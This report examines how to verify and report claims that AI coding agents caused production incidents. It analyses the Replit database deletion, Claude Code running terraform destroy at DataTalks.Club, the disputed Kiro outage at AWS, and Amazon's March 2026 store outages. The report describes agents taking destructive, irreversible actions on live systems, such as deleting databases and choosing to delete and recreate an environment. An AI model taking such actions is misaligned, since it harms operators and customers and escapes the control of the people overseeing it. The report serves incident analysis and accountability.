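# Documenting production incidents caused by AI coding agents: sources, verification and reporting standards

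## What it means to say that a coding agent caused an incident

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands through software tools, with or without a person approving each step. Companies and individuals now let such agents work on production, the live systems and data that customers use, and some have deleted data or interrupted services. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, in which Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, removed the production systems of the website DataTalks.Club.

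News stories tend to reduce such an incident to the claim that an AI agent caused the outage. That claim combines several assertions that rest on different evidence, and people who dispute it often dispute only one of them. Separating them requires some knowledge of how an agent can affect a live system.

### How an agent reaches a live system

A language model only produces text. The program around it turns some of that text into actions: the model proposes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next step. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) describes this loop as plan, act, observe and revise, and finds it both in terminal agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in agents inside code editors, such as Cursor. To work with a cloud service, an agent only needs credentials for the account and access to the cloud provider's command-line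 program. The credentials in that paper's tests were read-only. With credentials that allow writing, the same loop can change or delete whatever they cover.

*IAM roles*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that belongs to no single person. Anyone permitted to assume the role receives temporary credentials. An agent that works under a developer's role can therefore do what the developer can do, and investigators cannot tell from a log entry that shows only the role whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request. AWS has partly closed this gap. Its security blog describes a server through which agents can make over 15,000 kinds of request under a customer's existing permissions. AWS says that the servers it manages mark every resulting call, so customers can set different rules for AI and for people. Requests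 that an agent makes with the ordinary command-line program do not pass through those servers.

Many teams also describe their infrastructure in code. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that engineers write text files describing the servers, networks and databases they want, and Terraform compares that description with a state file, its record of what exists. A "plan" step previews the changes and an "apply" step makes them. If the state file is wrong or missing, the plan will be wrong. Claude Code ran the command `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club, which removes everything Terraform manages through the engineers' files.

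Teams usually test changes in staging, a copy of the system, before applying them to production. This protects production only if the two environments have separate credentials and data. At Replit, according to the account that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that even an agent in a sealed-off environment may affect production by triggering a deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases code, because the pipeline holds production credentials that the agent lacks.

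Saying that "a human was in the loop" conveys little unless the reader knows which approval steps were in force, because these vary a good deal. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode for Claude Code, in which the program asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Recent versions start most interactive sessions in auto mode instead, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. By default that model blocks production deployments and `terraform destroy`, though a user can clear many blocks by naming the specific action. It also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a boundary, but the program can lose the instruction when it shortens a long conversation, and Anthropic advises users who want a hard guarantee to set a fixed rule. GitHub restricts its cloud agent later in the process. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026)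 reports that the agent cannot approve or merge its own changes, and that the user who requested them cannot approve them either.

Some proposed uses would have agents act without human intervention. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, says that agents on call to repair faults will need permission to do this. He expects that one day such an agent will make a fault worse before anyone steps in, and that people will then have to make sense of the software and the agent together.

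### Five claims in one sentence

"An AI agent caused the outage" contains five claims, each of which can be true or false separately, although the later ones presuppose some of the earlier:

1. The event happened: a service stopped or degraded, or live data disappeared or leaked.
2. It had the stated extent, in hours, customers or records.
3. An agent took the action, rather than a person or an ordinary script.
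4. That action produced the harm.
5. A named condition, such as excess permissions, a missing review or a model's error, explains why.

Customers can often confirm for themselves that a service stopped, but it is harder for them to tell how many others were affected, and published details are often wrong. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could open and corrected 76 of the records, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. Whether anyone was harmed also needs checking. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures, counts harm as realized only when a real party suffered it, so a researcher's successful attack on a live product does not qualify unless it affected someone.

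An incident can be real even when the claim that an agent caused it is wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported on a Swedish television production that had lost a finished season. Wang and colleagues note that the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. Establishing that an agent acted requires evidence linking the command to an agent's session. Showing that it ran under a shared role is not enough.

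Timing is weak evidence that an agent's action caused an incident. If an agent changes a network setting at 10:00 and an online shop goes down at 10:05, the cause may still be a failed disk. To connect the two events, an investigator has to show which resource the command changed, what depended on it, and whether reversing the change restored the service.

The condition that explains the event is the hardest to establish and matters most for prevention. Wang and colleagues point out that a deletion could come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each has its own fix. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort possible causes into system factors (training, design, standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information supplied) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in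 what the agent did, such as overlooking an input, and the term does not assume a human-like mind. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works alongside practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent failures of the model originate elsewhere in the system. That is a reason for caution about "the AI made a mistake" as an explanation, even where an agent plainly issued the command.

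### What the AI did

"Involved AI" can describe very different events. Four causal roles cover most of them, here with invented examples:

- The AI acted itself: a developer asks an agent to free disk space, and it deletes the database of live orders.
- The AI gave advice that a person followed: an engineer types the command an assistant suggested for clearing a queue, and erases unsent invoices.
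- The AI wrote code that someone later deployed: a reviewer accepts an agent's currency routine, and two weeks later checkout fails for customers in Japan.
- The AI was merely present: an agent drafts documentation in one window while an engineer shuts down the wrong server in another.

The distinction mattered in a public dispute over incidents at Amazon in March 2026. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tooling. In that incident, according to the company, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), which recounts the exchange, reports that Amazon and the press disagreed about whether AI wrote the code. If Amazon's account is accurate, AI did not cause any of the incidents by writing faulty code, but it contributed to one by giving bad advice.

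The definition also determines which incidents are counted. Wang and colleagues count an agent incident only if the agent took an action through a tool, so they exclude bad advice. Kumar and colleagues include cases in which a person acted on AI output. These make up 36 of their 487 records, compared with 380 in which the agent acted. Most of the rest concern AI systems that were themselves the target. The curators marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 records, which suggests that public sources often leave that role unclear even to people looking for it.

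### Several causes at once

To decide whether something was a "but-for" cause of harm, lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened without it. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a US federal court's model instruction for juries in discrimination cases, tells jurors to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Both failures may be but-for causes, and a but-for cause need not be the only cause or the main one.

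In the case of the deleted orders, suppose the developer had given the agent an administrator role that covered both staging and production, the company required no second approval for deletions, and the agent sent the command without checking which environment the database belonged to. All three conditions pass the test. The cloud service would have refused the command under a narrower role, a competent second approver would have stopped it, and the agent would not have sent it if it had checked the environment and acted on the result. The company can truthfully speak of user error, since someone granted too broad a role, and a critic can truthfully speak of AI error. Companies and reporters still tend to argue as if only one of these could be true, as they did over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and an outage at Amazon Web Services.

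The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that accidents in well-defended systems need several contributors, none sufficient alone, and that naming a single "root cause" is therefore fundamentally wrong. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about website outages, adopts his view and adds that engineers who are uncomfortable talking about failure want to get the investigation over with, which favours simple answers. Cook's argument is a reason not to pick one condition and dismiss the others, but it is compatible with listing conditions and testing each one.

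"User error, not AI error" can still make sense as a statement about responsibility, which the law separates from factual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes cause in fact, usually judged by the but-for test, from "proximate" cause, which also requires the cause to be close enough to the harm for liability. Whether proximate cause is a matter of fact or of policy is contested. A company that names the user's mistake and leaves out the agent's has made a choice about responsibility, and logs alone cannot show whether that choice is right.

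The but-for test identifies no cause if an agent and a faulty clean-up script delete the same database at the same moment, because the data would still have been lost without either one. Courts generally hold both parties liable in such cases if both are culpable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With coding agents, the result also depends on what the developer would have done without the agent. The agent made a difference if she would have looked at the database first, but not if she would have typed the same command by hand. Published accounts rarely make clear which comparison is intended.

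A model may act differently on a second run of the same task, so investigators can often give only a probability that an incident would have happened under different conditions. Wang and colleagues define the effect of a suspected hazard, such as a shared database, as the probability of harm with the hazard present minus the probability with it absent. They keep the agent in both conditions, so their measure can help show whether the hazard mattered, but not how a person would have done in the agent's place.

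### Who holds the evidence

The operator, the company that runs the affected service, usually holds the most useful material: the instructions given to the agent, the record of its commands, the permissions in force and any approvals. The cloud provider has the audit log, which shows the identity that made each request and when. The maker of the coding tool may store session records. GitHub's agent, for instance, links each code change to the log of the session that produced it. The maker of the model, sometimes the same company, has the model itself and, for a while, the text sent to and from it. Customers know what stopped working and what they lost.

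*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates how this division affects an investigation, using an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm makes an unauthorized transaction. The firm can match logs and instructions but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether corrupted training data played a part. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from behaviour, and is materially less confident in the conclusion. Sometimes no single party can identify the agent. When an autonomous agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the company detected and contained it, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI, whose evaluation had produced the attack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports that the connection was found only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

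Evidence may also be unavailable because the AI company did not keep it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. A journalist who hears of an incident three months later may ask for a transcript that no longer exists.

For the Replit deletion, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) lists the evidence an insurer would want: the retained instructions, execution traces, database operations, the state of the backups, the agent's outputs and any human approvals. Outsiders typically see almost none of this evidence and have mostly had to work from other material. Press reports may rest on unnamed employees or leaked documents. Companies issue short statements without technical evidence or, less often, publish post-incident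 reports that cover the timeline, mechanism and repairs. People who lost data post their own accounts, sometimes including the agent's explanation. Logs, transcripts and code history occasionally become public. Researchers reconstruct incidents to test the reported cause, others catalogue them, and some companies must report to regulators. Primary sources are those with direct access to the event, such as the operator, the victim, the provider or the logs. They are not necessarily disinterested, since the operator, who knows most about what its agent did, also has the most to lose by describing it.

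## Press reports from unnamed employees: the Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. It drew little public attention until 20 February 2026, when the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes that led to the interruption. Amazon published a rebuttal within about a day. Neither side released a log or a transcript, so outsiders have had to compare the wording of the two accounts.

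### What the employees told the newspaper

The main account came from four people the Financial Times described as familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that they said a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and that the tool had chosen a plan to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem describing an outage of AWS's cost management features.

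According to several employees, there had recently been a second incident, linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. A senior AWS employee spoke of "at least two production outages" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same access, and in both cases the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

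Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, set a goal for 80 percent of relevant employees to use it weekly, and tracked adoption closely. Amazon also sells Kiro by subscription. The push for internal adoption and the subscription sales are both relevant to the motives of the people who spoke, on either side.

### What Amazon replied

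Amazon gave the Financial Times a defence before publication, and the newspaper printed it. The company called the December event "user error, not AI error" and said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". It said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which it classed as an access control problem, not an AI autonomy problem. It added that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action.

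Amazon then emailed other outlets and later published a post on its own news site. In the post, Amazon attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls" and said it affected only Cost Explorer. It said that computing, storage, databases and AI services were unaffected, and that no customer had inquired about the event. It also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, and called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

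GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, observed that the post largely restated a defence the Financial Times had already carried. The post differs slightly from the statement AWS sent to The Decoder. AWS told The Decoder that the event occurred in one of its two regions in mainland China, whereas the post gives the location as one of 39 regions worldwide. Both descriptions are accurate, but the post's makes the event sound much smaller. The post also omits the sentence about Kiro's default settings and mentions Kiro only in its title.

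### The two accounts, claim by claim

The dispute looks different under each of the five claims contained in "an AI agent caused the outage".

| Claim | Employees, in the Financial Times | Amazon | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | A customer-facing system was interrupted in mid-December | A service interruption in December | Agreed |
| Its extent | 13 hours; cost management features | "Brief"; Cost Explorer only; one region; no customer inquiries | Service agreed; duration and number of customers unanswered |
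| An agent acted | Engineers let Kiro make changes | AI tools "were involved", by coincidence | Not denied; no log published |
| The action produced the harm | Kiro's plan was to delete and recreate the environment | "The issue stemmed from a misconfigured role" | Not denied; mechanism unexplained |
| The condition that explains it | The operator's permissions, no second approval, no intervention | A misconfigured role; user error, "not AI" | Excess permissions agreed; the agent's share disputed |

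The duration is the most obvious gap. Amazon knew of the 13-hour figure but described the interruption only as "brief". If its own records showed a much shorter interruption, it had good reason to publish the number, so its silence counts slightly in favour of the employees' figure. But a service can run badly for 13 hours without being down the whole time, and neither account rules that out. The absence of customer inquiries does little to settle the question, because a customer who finds a spending chart unavailable may try again the next day.

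On the third claim, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had done anything, though many readers took its "not AI" that way. It said that AI tools were involved, that the engineer's permissions were too broad and that a person was at fault. All of this is compatible with Kiro having sent the command that deleted the environment. If Amazon knew that a person had typed the command, it could have ended the story by saying so. Its choice not to say so is reasonable grounds for believing the employees on this point, but not proof.

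Very little is public about how the change led to the interruption. Nobody has said which environment Kiro deleted, whether the deletion finished, or what restored the service. Engineers routinely repair test systems by deleting an environment and rebuilding it from its written description. In production, this makes the service unavailable until the rebuild is complete. A rebuild that ran into trouble could plausibly take 13 hours, but it is a guess that this happened here.

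The phrase "user error" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the engineer who worked with Kiro, or to whoever set up the role that gave that engineer too much access. Amazon described Kiro's default settings but did not say whether they were in force in December. If they were, Kiro requested approval before deleting and somebody gave it, and the company should ask why an engineer approved a deletion in production. If someone had switched the approval step off, no one may have seen the plan, and the company should ask why the tool could run there without prompts.

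Amazon listed mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards, which gives some support to the employees' claim that the engineers had needed no second approval. The Decoder went further and found the late introduction of these safeguards hard to reconcile with user error as the cause. That inference is weak, because peer review is a standard remedy for human mistakes, and a company that sincerely blamed an engineer might well introduce it.

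### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's main argument was that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is correct as a claim about what is possible, because a role gives the same access to a person, a script or an agent. Narrowing the role would therefore be a useful fix.

Ordinary automation can cause this kind of damage without an AI agent. Engadget noted that AWS's much larger outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours, and that the company blamed it on a bug in its automation software.

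However, the argument does not show that the agent made no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers make 10,000 changes by hand under a role that is too broad and delete a live environment once, while agents make 10,000 changes under the same role and do so 20 times. The same issue could occur with manual action, but using the agent would still multiply the risk by 20. Amazon's statement requires only that the risk with a person is above zero, so it does not conflict with the critics' complaint that the risk with an agent is higher.

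Amazon's argument, applied consistently, would also clear the engineer, since any other engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment too. Yet Amazon did not call the engineer's involvement a coincidence. It treated the role as the cause when explaining the AI's part, but still described the event as user error.

Settling the matter would require knowing how often people and agents had made changes under comparable roles, on comparable tasks, and how often each had interrupted a service. The history of the role would also help. Kiro's arrival would look more important if hundreds of engineers had used the same overly broad role for two years without harm than if someone had misconfigured it that morning. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this carries weight only if the company had looked for such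 evidence. It published neither a count of errors nor a count of changes, though it could probably have produced at least part of the count of changes, given how closely it tracked its employees' use of Kiro.

### The second event

Amazon's strongest language concerned the other incident, and here a reader of the company's post alone would come away with a wrong impression. The wording changed in three steps:

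1. Amazon told the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".
2. In its post, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".
3. After GeekWire published its story, an AWS spokesperson told the site that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, outside the AWS business, and that the newspaper was wrong on this point.

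All three statements can be true if the incident happened in another part of Amazon and did not affect AWS, including its customer-facing services. But "entirely false" suggests that the event was invented, while the clarification shows that the company was disputing where it happened. According to the spokesperson, a second event did happen, but the employees or the newspaper had placed it in the wrong division.

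This would be an easy mistake to make. The employee who said "we've already seen" two outages may have meant AWS or Amazon as a whole, and an engineer who hears about an incident from colleagues may not know which business owned the system. If Amazon is right, the error still matters, because a headline about two AWS outages is a claim about the reliability of a product that other companies buy. The rest of the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted. Amazon did not identify the service, the date or the effect, or say whether Amazon Q Developer had acted, advised someone or merely been in use. The second event therefore belongs in a record as acknowledged by the company, with its location corrected and the AI's causal role listed as unknown.

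### How newsrooms check people they do not name

Readers of the Kiro story cannot see how its unnamed sources were vetted, so they have to trust that process. Large news organizations publish their rules for using unnamed sources, which give some idea of the checks such a report should have gone through.

Reuters' *Standards & Values*, part of the news agency's handbook, tells journalists to prefer named sources in most circumstances because named sources are accountable for what they say. An older version of the handbook states, "Anonymous sources are the weakest sources" (Reuters, 2015). When a source is unnamed, reporters are asked to weigh the person's "track record, position and motive" and to cross-check wherever they can. Reuters considers two or more sources better than one. It runs a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when a trusted person has direct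 knowledge, and such a story needs special authorization. Reporters may not write "sources" when they have only one. If a supervisor asks on legitimate editorial grounds, they must disclose who the source is so that someone else can also assess the person.

Other newsrooms add a check by senior editors. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, published an internal newsroom memo that requires department heads to take a story to the top editors in advance if its main news element rests entirely on anonymous sources. The newsroom accepted that it would lose some scoops this way.

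The Kiro report does fairly well against rules of this kind. It cites four people for the December event, which is a respectable number, but they may not be independent sources. "Familiar with the matter" could describe an engineer who watched the session or a colleague who later read the internal postmortem. If all four had read the same document, the newspaper would in effect have had one source for the sequence of events, and the document's author might have been mistaken. Partly for this reason, Reuters asks its journalists to give as much context about a source as they can. The description "senior AWS employee" is more informative, but it applies to only one person, who gave a judgement as well as facts.

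The employees' motives are harder to assess from outside. Employees whose managers track their weekly use of an AI tool may resent it and enjoy seeing it fail. They may equally have spoken because they thought the practice was dangerous. The senior employee called the outages small, which matches Amazon's account and suggests that this source was not trying to exaggerate them. Amazon had a reason to play down the outages, because it was selling Kiro to the same customers who would read the story.

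Before publishing, journalists are also supposed to put the allegations to their subject. Reuters lists fair comment among its ten hallmarks, and Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) has a section on the right to reply. In this case, Amazon's comments confirmed that an event had happened, that AI tools were involved and that an engineer's permissions were too broad, so those points no longer depend on anonymous testimony. The 13-hour duration, the plan to delete and recreate, and the account of engineers leaving the agent to work alone still do.

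The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code* page, as it stood in October 2020, gave an address for correction requests and provided for a Complaints Commissioner where senior editors could not resolve a complaint. Amazon objected publicly, and may also have used this process. A public rebuttal reaches more people, but an outside adjudicator might have asked the company for documents.

Even when a newsroom follows all of these rules, readers cannot tell who the four people were, whether they learned of the event independently, or which of them supplied the phrase about deleting the environment. They also cannot compare the story with Amazon's internal postmortem, which would probably resolve most of the disagreement.

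### How the story changed in retelling

GeekWire noted that the Financial Times story had spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a widely followed news aggregator, before Amazon published its post. By then other outlets had rewritten the story many times. AP, the news agency, requires its reporters to attribute any disputable fact they have not witnessed, gathered or confirmed themselves. Most of the rewritten versions credited the Financial Times but still introduced mistakes.

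Some retellings changed the tool or the date. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* attributed both outages to Kiro, although the second involved Amazon Q Developer. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper running a Reuters story, placed both in December, although the original put only one in mid-December and the other at some point in recent months. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* misspelled the agent's name as "Koiro", and OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* reproduced the passage, including the misspelling. The repeated misspelling shows that the OODA Loop page should not be counted as independent confirmation of the Tom's Hardware article.

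Other changes affected the substance. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* correctly noted that Amazon had never released its internal report, but presented Amazon's defence, that the December interruption was "user error", as a finding by the Financial Times. A reader would conclude that the newspaper's own sources had blamed the engineer, and would miss the story's central disagreement between those sources and Amazon.

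The reported scale of the outage also grew. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* wrote of "internet outages", although what failed was a spending dashboard in one Chinese region. The phrase would suit the October 2025 AWS outage, which is easy to confuse with the Kiro one because both happened late in the same year and they lasted a similar time, 15 hours in October and reportedly 13 for Kiro. The October failure involved a data centre in northern Virginia and disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025). The story in The Standard ends with a paragraph on that "global disruption" and does not mention that Amazon had given it a different cause. Nothing in the paragraph is false, but someone who reads quickly, or who compiles a list of AI incidents from such stories, could conclude that Kiro had caused the October outage.

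Some outlets avoided this. Engadget described the October event separately and gave its cause. The Decoder updated its article on the day of publication to add Amazon's full statement and explain that the internal postmortem concerned cost management features, not AWS as a whole.

According to Fortune (2026), Amazon again spoke of "user error" in March, when reporters asked about outages at its online store. A search for the phrase now turns up reports about several different events.

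### The Swedish television season

The employees' main claim about Kiro, that an agent was involved, held up after Amazon responded, unlike the main claim in the October 2026 report about the lost Swedish television season.

On 14 October the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Örn (2026) summarized the claim in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* for the Swedish news site Omni. According to that summary, the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited material, and the agent had erased the whole project beyond recovery, along with many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that a "technical breakdown" had forced it to postpone the premiere, but its press officer did not know of the claim about AI.

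That reply neither confirmed nor denied the incident, since a press officer may not have heard of it even if it happened. Outlets treated the uncertainty differently. Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), based on a news agency's text, led with the breakdown and reported that "large parts" of the programme were gone, while others reported that the entire season was. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) phrased the claim as a question and called it disputed on the first day. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* led with the agent and qualified the claim with "reportedly".

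TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then told Aftonbladet that AI was not responsible and that a backup had failed. Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 had investigated and found that human error, not AI, had deleted the show. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. The television trade publication C21Media reported the same denial in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*.

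The finding deserves more weight than the original claim. A named executive announced it after an investigation, and "No AI involved" rules out a possibility that Amazon left open, that the human error was giving an agent access to the server. TV4 also gained little by blaming a person instead of an agent, since a human mistake and a failed backup are hardly more flattering. However, Aftonbladet reported that the server belonged to the production company, Mastiff, so TV4 may have relied on what its contractor told it. The public evidence is a company statement of the investigation's result, with no description of how the deletion happened, who carried it out or what the logs contain. Aftonbladet's sources may have known something that TV4 did not, but until one of them provides evidence of it, the case should not count as an incident caused by an agent.

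The correction spread more slowly than the claim. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the broadcaster TV4's explanation, human error and a failed backup, in the line under its headline, but the article below states as fact that an AI agent deleted the season. *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* (Utley, 2026) still attributed the deletion to AI in its headline on 16 October, after Prada's article had reported TV4's explanation.

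## Leaked internal documents: the Amazon store outages of March 2026

In the first week of March 2026, several outages hit Amazon's online store, which is a separate business from the cloud service in the Kiro case. The Financial Times, CNBC and Business Insider cited internal Amazon documents about the outages, not just employees' recollections. An early version of one document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a months-long run of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Amazon then said publicly that only one of the outages had involved AI tools.

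### The sequence of events

On Monday 2 March, Amazon's checkout pages showed customers incorrect delivery times. Business Insider later reported on internal documents about the damage. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV's account of that report, the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces worldwide, and Amazon's AI assistant Q helped trigger it.

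A larger outage followed on Thursday 5 March. From about 2 p.m. New York time, some customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Rooprai reported for Reuters that day that complaints on Downdetector, which collects users' outage reports, had peaked at about 22,000 and fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m. Amazon apologized and attributed the problem to "a software code deployment". According to the internal documents, Amazon lost about 6.3 million orders, and the cause was a production change that someone had deployed without formal documentation and approval.

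In the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week. Amazon's retail technology staff reviewed recent outages on Tuesday 10 March at their weekly operations meeting, This Week in Stores Tech. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who oversees the store's infrastructure, had told them by email that the site's availability "has not been good recently".

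The Financial Times cited this email and a briefing note for the meeting. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault did widespread damage, and listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* also reports that the note named generative AI tools as a contributing factor, and that it described the safeguards for them as still incomplete. Amazon published its reply on 11 March.

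The documents revealed far more about the scale of the outages than any public source had. Downdetector counts only people who report a problem, and Amazon's apology had referred to "some customers". Amazon's internal figure of 6.3 million lost orders suggests a much more serious failure. The figure is presumably an estimate, because orders that were never placed can't be counted, and some shoppers will have come back the next day. Amazon did not address the figures in its reply.

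### Which outage the documents linked to AI

The internal documents, as Business Insider reported them, gave the two outages different causes.

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers experienced | Incorrect delivery times at checkout | No checkout, prices or account pages, for about six hours |
| Lost orders | About 120,000 | About 6.3 million |
| Cause in the internal documents | Partly the AI tool Q | A change deployed outside the formal approval process |
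| Amazon's explanation at the time | None reported | "A software code deployment" |

The reported link to AI concerns the smaller event, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the combined loss. An AI tool may still have helped write the change that failed on 5 March, but the reported explanation is that someone skipped an approval process, which can happen whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code.

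Many retellings shifted the blame for the larger figure, 6.3 million lost orders, to AI. The clearest example is AI Productivity's *Amazon's AI Coding Tools Contributed to 6.3 Million Lost Orders*, whose body text connects Q only with the 2 March incident. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* reproduced a social media post that blamed Kiro, a different tool, for the six-hour outage and the 6.3 million lost orders.

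Other writers made the same connection without using the number. The headline of Roytburg's article attributes the store's crash to advice from an old wiki, and the only outage the article describes is the six-hour one. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the six-hour outage as a lesson in the risks of deploying AI, though it also reports Amazon's denial. The mistake is easy to make because readers remembered the six-hour outage and the briefing note was the news, so writers put the two in neighbouring sentences and readers inferred that one caused the other.

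Publications also misreported or contradicted Amazon's denial that AI-written code was involved. eWeek published *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* the day after the denial. The HR Digest reported that Amazon had linked one incident to AI-written code, when Amazon had said there were none. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) also blamed AI-assisted code for outages at AWS.

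### What Amazon conceded and what it denied

According to Amazon, in the one incident that involved AI tooling, an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, the incident belongs with cases in which a person followed an AI tool's advice. Amazon did not date the incident. The 2 March outage is the most likely candidate because the internal documents mention Q in connection with it, but Amazon has not confirmed this.

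In the same post, Amazon called the cause of this incident "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. That is hard to reconcile with the wiki account. If the engineer would not have made the change without the tool's advice, the advice was a but-for cause, as were the missing limits on the damage.

Amazon's best argument would be that the engineer might have made the same mistake by reading the outdated page without the tool. But Amazon wrote that the tool "inferred" the advice, which suggests that the page did not state it outright. A person reading the page might also have noticed its age. Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, concludes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) that the distinction between bad code and bad advice "is not the defense Amazon thinks it is".

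Amazon's denial about AI-written code is clearer, but it addresses a narrower claim than the one in the briefing note. An engineer who types a command on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. The note also described a trend since the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covered "a few recent outages" within about a week, so both accounts could be accurate for the periods they cover. Amazon also called the outages separate and unrelated, but unrelated faults can still become more frequent for a shared reason, such as weaker review.

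Amazon did not explain how it determined that none of the code came from an AI tool. The company encourages its engineers to use such tools, so it would need a reliable record of who or what wrote each change to rule them out.

Amazon's denial that AWS was involved has better support, because Amazon made it before the reports linking the store's outages to AI. On 5 March a spokesperson told Bloomberg that AWS was functioning normally. Transport Topics' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers*, which carried the Bloomberg story, adds that the AWS status page showed no new problem likely to affect the store in North America. However, both the statement and the status page come from Amazon, which was already disputing the coverage of Kiro.

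The last dispute was over approvals. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell had written that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, but it was tightening approvals in general. Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, under which engineers had to get two people to review their work, document each change and pass automated checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the company's denial that senior engineers must approve every AI-assisted change.

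Both can be true if the reset applied to all changes in those systems, whether people or AI wrote them. Treadwell may have proposed the AI-specific rule and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misread his email. Either way, a leaked plan is weak evidence that a company carried it out.

### What a leaked draft can prove

The first step in verifying a leaked document is to establish that it is genuine. The Amazon documents probably were, because three news organizations reported on internal papers about the same meeting, they quoted an executive by name, and Amazon disputed the coverage's claims without calling any document a forgery.

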